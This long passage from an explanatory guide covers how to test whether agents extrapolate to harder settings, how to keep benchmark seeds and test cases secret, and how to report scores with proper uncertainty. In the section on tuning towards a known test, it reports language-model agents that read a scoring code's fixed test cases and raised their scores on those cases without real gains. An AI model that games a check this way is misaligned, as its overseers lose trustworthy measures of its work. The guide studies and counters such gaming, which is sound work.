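For the exploratory tests, they chose a cut-off below which the untrained model solved under half of the problems, to leave room for improvement. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at levels 1 and 2 and tested it on higher levels.

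How much of the improvement carried over to harder levels depended on the subject. In logic puzzles, training raised accuracy by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points at harder levels, so about 87% of the improvement carried over. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points, so only about a quarter did.

On the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the researchers extended training to level 4, so the failure at level 5 can't be due simply to a large jump in difficulty.

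Training rarely helped the model combine skills, and in most cases accuracy stayed near zero when a problem needed a new method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a follow-up with generated programming tasks, reports better results on combining skills. A model trained only on the lowest of four difficulty tiers improved on the other three, though by less at each higher tier. It still scored near zero on tasks that required it to work out a new kind of behaviour.

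For language models too, an unfamiliar representation can be a bigger obstacle than a rise in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on 802 tasks up to a fixed complexity. Every training method except plain imitation of example answers improved results on more complex tasks. When the researchers kept the procedure but changed how they represented the task, results barely improved or got worse.

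*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) suggests that training on harder problems is not always the best preparation for them. Its models learned to plan routes through networks of points. Once a model had discovered a working strategy, it could apply it to longer routes than it had trained on, including lengths it failed to learn when trained on them directly. Beyond a certain length the strategy stopped working, and several models scored well below random guessing. A score that low means the model is consistently following a flawed rule, which a tester can investigate by looking at the wrong answers.

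Researchers also use harder levels to compare training methods. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents played *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, with extra boxes and *MineSweeper* with extra mines. Scores fell for both training methods, but at the hardest setting the paper's new method led by 10 points in *Sokoban* and 5 in *MineSweeper*. Such a lead may carry over from the trained levels, so judging whether a method extrapolates better also requires comparing scores on those levels.

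### A falling curve with disputed causes

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument about what it means when a model's accuracy falls as problems get harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave four puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Two of the puzzles caused most of the dispute:

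- Tower of Hanoi: the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.
- River Crossing: several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

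Every model's accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. The collapse began at 7 or 8 disks in Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs in River Crossing, a level that can be solved in 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less working, although most had plenty of their 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

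Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus, blamed the collapse on the design of the tests. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had set such puzzles and marked every answer wrong. They later restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle held, because the collapse had begun at three pairs.

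In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran River Crossing on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, yet reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor leaves their own agent. A hundred pairs take 197 crossings, but these repeat the same two moves, so the number of pairs is a poor difficulty setting.

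Lawsen also argued that long answers in Tower of Hanoi run into output limits. He estimated 10 tokens per move, which makes 64,000 tokens enough for 12 disks, but the models failed well before that point. He suggested that they were choosing to stop early, and quoted one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the errors came early in the answers. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with 10. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and the model they tested still failed from about 8 disks.

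Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but acknowledges that he ran few trials. This shows that the models can reproduce a well-known algorithm, which is different from carrying it out. When Shojaee and colleagues included the algorithm in the question, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

Small slips may explain part of the fall. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports tests on the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, in which models had to give only the first c moves. The researchers relabelled the disks at random so that models could not recall the answer. Accuracy fell as c grew, along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. But a constant chance of error per move does not fit the Apple results. With one, a model that solved 5 disks (31 moves) 95% of the time would solve 8 disks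 (255 moves) about 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but almost all the solutions in its working were wrong with 8. For slips to explain this, the chance of error per move would have to rise with the number of disks.

Sun and colleagues found signs of yet another cause in a matrix problem from their own tests. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, calculation fell from about 65% of the working to under 40% as the matrices grew, and guesses took its place. The remaining calculations were mostly correct. Another language model sorted the working into these categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but accumulated arithmetic slips do not seem to explain the trend.

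The Apple test also lacked a known cut-off, because nobody outside the companies knows which puzzle sizes were in the models' training data. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. Their curves show the size at which the models stopped succeeding, but not whether that size was within the range they were trained on.

That point has since moved a long way. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures the difficulty of block-stacking puzzles by multiplying the height of the towers, their width and the number of goals. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans up to a product of roughly 40,000, after which failures became frequent. Each plan was either the shortest possible or a failure, with no gradual increase in unnecessary steps beforehand, so a tester who stopped at 30,000 would have had no warning.

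Researchers now design tests to separate some of these causes. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the position. *Lost in Context* (2026) includes a grid task whose instructions tell the model to answer "No valid solution exists" if there is no route.

### Where to cut the robot's settings

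The designers of the invented robot need a cut-off with enough variety below it and achievable levels above it. To check whether the higher levels are achievable, they can use the reference robot, which trains on all ten settings. If it crosses 75% of grids at setting 9, that setting is a fair test for a robot trained only up to setting 6. If it crosses 5%, nearly every robot will fail and the test will reveal little.

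The designers also need to know at which setting the robot starts to need new skills. On a large grid, randomly placed walls usually cut one side off from the other once they fill about 41% of the squares, which would be about 26 of the robot's 64. The generator tries to place 24 walls at setting 5 and 28 at setting 6, so around there it should start to reject many walls, leaving a winding route with dead ends. If training stops at setting 6, the robot has already practised on some grids like this, and settings 7 to 9 mostly require the same skills. If training stopped at setting 4, the test would come closer to measuring whether a robot used to open grids can work out for itself how to deal with dead ends. An 8×8 grid is too small for the 41% figure to be exact, so the designers should count the dead ends and the places where the route doubles back in a sample of grids at each setting.

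One middle value should stay out of training as well. Suppose the robot practises on settings 0 to 2 and 4 to 6, and the designers test it on setting 3 with new seeds. Setting 3 is unfamiliar to the robot but easier than settings 4 to 6. If the robot crosses 95% of grids at settings 2 and 4 but only 70% at setting 3, its skill depends on particular numbers of walls, and failure at setting 7 would be unsurprising. If it crosses 95% at setting 3 and 40% at setting 7, it can handle a gap within its training range but not a setting beyond that range. The training program has to skip setting 3 even when it raises the difficulty automatically.

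Several controls can then narrow down the cause of a failure at settings 7 to 9:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The grids are harder for any robot | Compare with the reference robot at the same setting |
| The battery runs out | Repeat the test with 1,000 moves instead of 100 |
| The routes are longer | Compare grids at settings 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 whose shortest routes have the same length |
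| The robot can't double back | Score separately the grids whose shortest route includes opposite directions |
| The robot depends on having walls nearby | Test it on grids with no walls at all |

The battery control works only if the robot can't see its remaining charge, because a reading of 1,000 would itself be unfamiliar. The test without walls covers the lower end of the range, where the Zelda agents unexpectedly failed. This test has 64 possible layouts, and the designers can run all of them.

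Testing settings 7, 8 and 9 separately also shows whether any decline is gradual or sudden. Suppose the robot crosses 90% of grids at setting 6, then 84%, 76% and 67%, while the reference robot goes from 92% to 87%, 81% and 75%. The trained robot falls only a little further behind at each step, so most of its decline comes from the grids getting harder. If it instead dropped from 90% at setting 6 to 15% at setting 7, while the reference robot still crossed 87%, the designers would have good reason to think that its skill doesn't extend beyond the settings it trained on.

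## Keeping the test conditions secret

Withholding harder grids from training does little good if the invented robot's designers test every new version on those grids and keep the changes that raise its score. Testers therefore have to decide who may know the seeds and difficulty settings, and when.

### The developer, the training program and the agent

| Who could use the information | What could go wrong | Precaution |
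|---|---|---|
| The developer | Adjusts the robot to the test grids, or picks the version that happens to do best on them | Keep the seeds, and sometimes the settings, from the developer until the test is over |
| The training program | Uses test grids for practice | Reserve some seeds and block settings 7 to 9 |
| The robot during the test | Looks up a stored route from the seed number or a file | Show the robot only the grid |

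The training program has to avoid the test grids, but if the testers give it a list of them, the developer can read the list too. The testers can instead announce that training may use only seeds below 3 billion, and secretly pick the test seeds from the rest. Different seeds sometimes produce the same grid, so the testers should also compare the test grids with a log of the training grids afterwards.

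Even if the seeds are secret, a developer who knows that the test covers difficulty settings 7 to 9 can train an agent on those settings with other seeds, and the test will no longer measure extrapolation. The settings can safely be public if the testers run the training themselves, or if they trust the developer to train only on settings up to 6.

### Memorized questions

The simplest reason to keep test conditions secret is that an agent may remember the answers. This is a particular problem for language models, which train on huge amounts of web text, including published test questions.

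*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured how well nine models remembered well-known riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Models that reproduced more riddles nearly verbatim also tended to solve more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But a stronger model may both remember more and reason better, so comparing models can't separate the effects of memory and reasoning.

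*From Small to Large* (2026) compares each model with itself. On multiple-choice medical questions, twelve models scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher on those they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. This is better evidence, although a simply worded question may be easier both to remember and to answer. Memory does not seem to explain why larger models did better, because the questions that only the larger model answered correctly tended to be less familiar to it.

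Researchers can also change the details of a question while still testing the same skill. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models often did worse on the new versions, which suggested that they had memorized some of the originals.

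*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on 15 of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Originals, first study | New versions, first study | Originals, repeat | New versions, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 88.2 |
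| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 42.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 27.5 |

All 15 models again scored lower on the new versions, by 0.2 to 20.3 points. But they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to contain easier numbers than the new versions, every model's score would fall for that reason alone. The drops are consistent with memorization but do not measure it precisely.

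Other comparisons have similar problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, where many of the original questions were also available online. But indirect wording can make a question harder to understand as well as less familiar.

*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) compares programming tasks based on questions posted online before and after June 2024. Pass rates were only about 3.5% lower on the newer tasks, and some models did better on them. There were just 96 newer tasks, and the researchers do not treat the result as conclusive. The test also included models released in 2026, which had probably trained on text from after June 2024, so the date does not reliably separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

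A model that has not memorized the answer to a new question may still apply a memorized method. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates mathematics questions with altered rules, so that ordinary arithmetic usually gives the wrong answer. Even the strongest models tested kept reverting to ordinary arithmetic after seeing examples of the new rules.

### Tuning towards a known test

Developers can also fit a system to a test it has never trained on, and language-model agents can now do this themselves. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score on signal-processing tasks. The researchers let the agents read the scoring code, including the fixed test cases, in some runs and hid it in others.

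Reading the code raised scores on those test cases by 0.093 on average. On new kinds of signal and noise, the average gain was only 0.009. One of the three methods still gained 0.066, while the other two each lost 0.020. These differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs per condition.

The scoring code also described the task and the scoring rule, which can help an agent write a better program. This may be why one method kept most of its gain. Testers can publish the scoring rule and keep the test cases secret, so that agents have the useful information without the answers.

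### The best of a hundred equal entries

A test can give misleading results even if nobody has seen it. Suppose 100 teams enter robots in a contest, and every robot can cross exactly half of all possible grids at settings 7 to 9. The organizers test all the robots on the same 100 secret grids.

If each robot succeeds on a different random half of the grids, its score behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The average is 50, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 100 such scores is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner gets around 62%. On 100 new grids, the same robot would probably score about 50%.

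Using more grids reduces the problem. With 1,000 grids the winner would score about 54%, and with 10,000 about 51%. The effect is also smaller when the robots are similar, because they then tend to succeed and fail on the same grids.

One developer can get the same advantage by submitting many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

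Repeated testing does more damage when each new attempt builds on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen as if by a coin toss, so no method could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy.

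They then imitated a common way of building a classifier:

1. For each of the 10,000 positions, measure how strongly the number there correlates with the label, in both the training and the holdout data.
2. Keep the positions where both correlations are large enough and point in the same direction.
3. Combine the 500 that have the strongest correlations in the training data.

The finished classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets, but about 50% accurate on fresh data. Each of the 500 chosen numbers happened to correlate slightly with the holdout labels, and these chance correlations added up. The robot's designers could make the same mistake by trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that raise its score on the secret grids.

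Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a competitor could exploit this deliberately. In many machine learning contests, competitors submit predicted labels and receive a score. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and combines them into a final entry by taking the majority guess for each label. On a test with n labels, this entry beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on other data.

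Real competitors may do much less harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality. Kaggle, which ran the contest, used 3,600 photos for the public ranking and held back 8,400 for the final one. The leading entries had slightly larger errors on the public photos, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test does little harm if competitors use it only to check for clear improvements.

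### Giving less feedback

Blum and Hardt propose making this habit a rule. Their method, the Ladder, shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the robot's best result is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a new version that crosses 71% of the grids still appears as 70%. The designers can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse, so they can't build on small gains that came from chance.

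A score between 0 and 100% can rise by 2 points at most 50 times, which limits how much the designers can learn about the secret grids, however many versions they submit. With k submissions and n secret grids, the Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) under ordinary scoring. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the expression for ordinary scoring by 10 but the Ladder's by only about 1.3.

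This guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competitor with M accounts can force the organizers to use a test set about M times as large to keep the same accuracy.

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout for checking many ideas against one holdout set. It compares the results on the training and holdout data. If they are close, the researcher learns only that they are close; otherwise, the researcher receives the holdout result with random noise added. The method stops answering after a limited number of such differences. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63% result, though its answers could be wrong by up to about 4 points.

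*The Generic Holdout* (2018) goes further, with a method that returns only yes or no. For the robot, the question might be whether it crosses at least 80% of the grids at setting 7. The designers would learn whether it passed, but little about how to improve it.

These methods are most useful when test data are scarce. Dwork and colleagues note that before their work, the only known safe approach was to collect a new holdout set whenever a decision depended on earlier results. Collecting new hospital records is expensive, but a generator can easily produce new test environments. For the robot, the simplest solution is to give feedback on a development set and test the final version on newly generated environments.

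### Secret games in the Procgen competition

In 2020, the organizers of a public competition based on Procgen kept whole games secret as well as test levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, which attracted 545 registered participants and 4,805 submissions.

Competitors submitted code for training an agent. They weren't allowed to include a trained network, and the organizers' system deleted large files from each submission. The organizers ran the code on their own machines, where it trained a separate agent for each game. Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours to train on one graphics processor.

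The final evaluation used Procgen's 16 public games and four secret ones, called *Caterpillar*, *Gemjourney*, *Hovercraft* and *Safezone*. In the generalization track, each agent trained on 200 levels of its game, even if the game was secret, and the organizers tested it on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. They were testing whether a learning method would work on games that its developers had not tuned it for.

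The seeds needed little protection because the chance that 1,000 random test levels included any of the 200 training seeds was only about 1 in 20,000. A reply in the competition forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?* also calls repeats unlikely.

In a second track, agents could train on unlimited levels. The table gives some of the final scores, on Procgen's usual scale from 0 to 1.

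| Entry | 200 training levels | Rank | Unlimited training levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (Toyota Research Institute) | 0.608 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
| MSRL (Microsoft Research) | 0.529 | 2 | 0.670 | 7 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 8 | 0.734 | 2 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 | 10 | 0.692 | 6 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.200 | 11 | 0.370 | 11 |

The winner scored three times as high as the baseline, but much of the difference probably came from careful tuning. The baseline was PPO as the original Procgen paper described it. The Microsoft team also used PPO and reached 0.529, mainly by tuning its settings, enlarging the network and discouraging large weights. The rankings show that a method can learn quickly from unlimited levels and still generalize poorly from 200. Schapke's entry, for example, came second in one track and eighth in the other.

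The four secret games also made up only 20% of the final score, which was the average over all 20 games. Competitors never had access to these four, but the organizers had already used one of them, *Caterpillar*, for half of the score in the first round and all four for half of the score in the second. A team that resubmitted its code could use those scores to see which changes helped.

The organizers also ran each finalist three times and counted only its best result. This favours methods whose results vary a lot, since the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A stricter design would have built new games for the final round, averaged the three runs, and reported results on the secret games separately.

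### ARC-AGI-3's handmade environments

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, went further in separating its public and secret material. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games on a 64×64 grid. An agent receives no instructions and has to find out what its actions do and how to win. Developers at the foundation's game studio designed each environment individually, and the paper doesn't describe a program that generates them from seeds.

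There are 25 public environments and 110 secret ones, in two sets of 55. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards the "fully private" set more closely and uses it for its prize competition. The secret environments are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so the difference between an agent's public and secret scores doesn't measure only overfitting.

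The foundation made the two groups different because it believes that models could practise for the secret tasks in its earlier tests, where the public and secret tasks were similar. A developer could ask a model to invent tasks like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the correct ones. After millions of such tasks, the model would have practised on something close to almost every secret task without seeing any of them.

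As evidence, the foundation cites a trial of Google's Gemini 3. The test's public tasks represent colours by numbers, for example green by 3. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor this code, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. This suggests that the model had trained on a lot of material from the test, but doesn't prove that its developers targeted the test or that any secret tasks leaked.

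Early trials of ARC-AGI-3 showed that tuning to known environments can greatly raise a model's score. Researchers used three public environments to develop a harness, which is software that manages a model's memory and tools, without access to the other public environments. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one environment, compared with 0% without the harness. On another environment, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

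The foundation therefore never ranks systems by their public scores. It has released a program that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying human players' moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari.

The best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set when the test came out in March 2026. By September, the foundation had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A model can't reach that score by replaying the public solutions, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on similar games because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on.

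### New seeds do not hide a public generator

A public generator makes practice on lookalike tasks even easier, because a developer doesn't have to invent the tasks. If the hypothetical robot's generator is public, anyone can train a robot on millions of its grids at settings 7 to 9. A fresh draw will probably contain grids that robot hasn't seen, but they will be of the same kind as those it practised on.

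GSM-Symbolic has this weakness too. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version from Reasoning Gym, a public library of problem generators. Each problem comes from a fixed set of templates in which only the names and numbers change. A model that has learned how to solve each template will do well on newly generated problems, even if it can't solve a similar problem with different wording. This is an example of what researchers call generator overfitting.

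Testers can reduce the advantage by keeping part of the generator secret. They could withhold some templates in GSM-Symbolic, and some wall patterns or colours in the robot's tests. If the whole generator is public, a good score on new seeds is weak evidence of how an agent would do on levels that its developer could not practise on.

### Seeds that nobody could have chosen

Secret seeds also let the organizers cheat. They could try many sets of seeds and keep the one on which a favoured agent does best. One solution is to derive the seeds from a number that neither the organizers nor the competitors can control, and that nobody knows until all entries are final.

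SMT-COMP, an annual contest between programs that check whether logical formulas can be true, has long kept its test conditions secret. Under earlier rules, the organizers were to compute the random seed from the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index a few days after the deadline for final entries. In another year, competitors also had to submit numbers in advance for scrambling the problems.

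*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) still ties the random seed to the stock exchange. The contest may start only after the exchange opens on the day after the final deadline. Every tool that needs random numbers, including the one that selects problems, uses the same seed. A scrambler also changes the form of each problem so that programs can't recognize it from the public collection.

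Other organizers care more about making the selection easy to reproduce. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, describes in *Benchmarks selection* (2026) how it chose problems for a similar contest. It used 2026 as the seed and published the selection program and the version of the system library the program ran on, so that anyone could repeat the selection. Using an obvious seed makes it hard for organizers to choose a seed that suits them, but competitors who know the program and the available problems could predict the selection.

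If the organizers choose the seeds in advance, they can publish a hash of the list before the contest and the list itself afterwards. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one seed changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. Once the list is out, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the code published earlier.

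The file should also contain a long string of random characters, so that guessing its contents from the hash is impractical. If the organizers hashed only a 32-bit number from which they will derive all the test seeds, a competitor could hash all 4 billion possibilities on an ordinary computer within minutes and find the right one.

A matching hash proves that the organizers did not change the list after publishing the code. It doesn't prove that they chose the list fairly or kept it from their friends. The stock exchange method has a different weakness, because the index has only some tens of thousands of plausible opening values. With a fast generator, a competitor could build the test for each value in advance. The robot's testers can combine the two methods:

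1. Fix the generator's version, the settings, the number of grids and the scoring rule.
2. Put these in a file with a long random secret, and publish the file's hash.
3. Close the contest to new entries and changes.
4. Wait for the next opening value of the index, and use a published formula to compute the test seeds from that value and the secret.
5. Run the test, then publish the secret, the seeds and the results.

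The testers can't choose the seeds, because they don't know the opening value when they publish the hash, and competitors can't predict them without the secret. The method works only if competitors can't change their robots after the deadline, so the testers should hold copies of the robots or publish hashes of them.

### What secrecy costs

While a test is secret, outsiders can't repeat it or check it for mistakes. Some of the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's puzzle study had no solution, and critics could point this out because the researchers had described the puzzles publicly. Readers couldn't have discovered the error from the scores alone. Keeping the *Jumper* levels secret would also have hidden the bug that makes about 7% of them nearly worthless.

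The organizers have to do more of the checking themselves. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had ten members of the public try each environment and accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. It also ran random play for up to a million steps to find crashes and levels that an agent could win by luck. The robot's testers can run a solver on every grid, which is cheaper than testing with people, then let an independent group inspect the secret set and rerun a few of the tests.

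Secrecy also means the organizers must run everything themselves. During the Procgen competition, they produced more than 172,000 saved agents. The ARC Prize Foundation says a full test of an advanced model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To limit the cost, the foundation stops an agent on any level once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person. Most research groups could not afford such a test for every version of every agent, so they still need a public development set.

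The best remedy for most of these problems is to retire the test after a fixed period or number of submissions. The organizers then publish the old levels, the code that generated them and the scores on each level. Outsiders can repeat the results and report faulty levels, and the organizers can correct the published scores. A generator can produce replacement levels with little effort, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation would have to design new environments by hand.

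A new test may be slightly easier or harder than the old one, even at the same settings, so the testers should run a few unchanged reference robots on both. If those robots cross 75% of the old grids and 71% of the new ones, a new entry that crosses 72% may be as good as an earlier entry that crossed 76%.

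## Scoring the agent and reporting the result

A test produces a list of returns, one for each episode. The testers need to turn this list into a claim, such as "the robot crosses 90% of grids at setting 6", and say how far the true figure could be from 90%.

### Putting scores on one scale

The invented robot's score is a plain percentage, but most games have their own points systems, and a return of 8 may be excellent in one and poor in another. Cobbe and colleagues therefore convert the average return R in each Procgen game to a normalized return:

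R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are fixed numbers for each game, chosen so that almost all returns fall between them. If they are 5 and 10, an average return of 8 becomes 0.6. The researchers then take the mean over the 16 games. They designed the games to be similarly difficult, so that a few games would not dominate the mean.

The choice of scale can change how large an improvement looks. Many papers divide each Procgen score by PPO's score. Suppose PPO earns 0.5 points in one game and 8 in another, both out of 10, and a new method earns 1.5 and 8. The ratios are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the new method seems twice as good. With normalized returns, the average rises only from 0.425 to 0.475. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a few games heavily influenced such ratios on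 Procgen, and they recommend normalizing with the minimum and maximum scores instead.

Averaging across difficulty settings needs the same care. In Justesen's Zelda game, harder levels offer more points, so each setting needs its own R_min and R_max. The average also depends on which settings are included. A robot that crosses every grid at setting 0 and 67% of grids at setting 9 could average 90% over all ten settings but only 76% over settings 7 to 9. The average is useful if the mix of settings matches what the robot will meet in use. Otherwise, the separate scores are more informative.

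### How precise is 90%?

Suppose the robot crosses 900 of 1,000 new grids, all drawn independently at the same setting, with one attempt at each. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of grids to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so the result is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. If the testers repeated the procedure many times with new grids, about 95% of the intervals would contain the robot's true success rate. With 100 grids, the margin would be 5.9 points. Halving the 1.9-point margin would take 4,000 grids.

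When testers compare two robots, they should run both on the same grids. Suppose one robot crosses 90% of its grids and the other crosses 88%. If each had its own sample of 1,000 grids, the difference would be 2 points plus or minus 2.7, which could easily be due to chance. If they share the same 1,000 grids, testers can count the grids where the results differ. If the first robot crosses 30 grids that the second fails, and the second crosses 10 that the first fails, the difference is still 2 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 1.2. It shrinks because many grids are easy or hard for both robots, and sharing them removes that source of variation.

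### Five seeds are not a thousand levels

The calculation for a single robot assumed 1,000 different grids. If the testers instead run 200 episodes on each of five seeds, they still get 1,000 results but learn much less. If neither the grids nor the robot's choices involve chance, every attempt at a grid ends the same way, so the 1,000 episodes contain only five separate results. A robot that crosses 90% of all grids then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of crossing all five and getting a perfect score.

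Slipping wheels would make attempts at the same grid differ, but a hard grid would still be hard every time. If the agent attempts each grid m times and results on the same grid have a correlation of ρ, N attempts give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) attempts at different grids. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 10 at different grids.

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so people who test them face this problem too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier work showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same question.

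### One robot or a training method

Testing one trained robot, even on a million grids, measures only that robot. Another robot trained in the same way might score quite differently, because it can start with different random network weights and then see different data as it learns. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to running rats through a maze, where one rat's time is weak evidence about its subspecies.

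A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs. To find out how many, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew smaller groups of runs to see how much a published result could vary. They found that roughly 50 to 100 runs were needed for the usual measure, the median score across games. Most earlier studies had used three or five runs, and researchers commonly thought 20 or 30 would be enough.

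Few groups can afford that, so the researchers recommend showing the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from these runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

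This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. The researchers also prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, because it varies less than the median. It is a sensible measure for comparing algorithms, but it excludes the worst results, which may matter most to someone who has to rely on the agent.

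They also examined one paper's claim that its method, UCB-DrAC, improved on prioritized level replay in Procgen. They found that a run of UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of scoring higher than a run of prioritized level replay on a randomly chosen game.

The confidence interval for a mean is also a poor measure of how much individual runs vary. It narrows as researchers add runs, while the differences between runs remain. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include those scores. For example, if 70% of runs score 100 and 30% score 0, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46, so the range is 24 to 116. Tanaka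 and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only five runs, designers can list all five scores.

Large variation can also make a weak method look as good as the best. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs for each combination. On one robot, the best method averaged 91.2%. A method that averaged 90.2% was significantly worse, but one that averaged only 70.3% was not, because its standard deviation was 26.4 points. Five runs with that much variation are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but that is not evidence that the method is as good as the best.

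### What a perfect score leaves open

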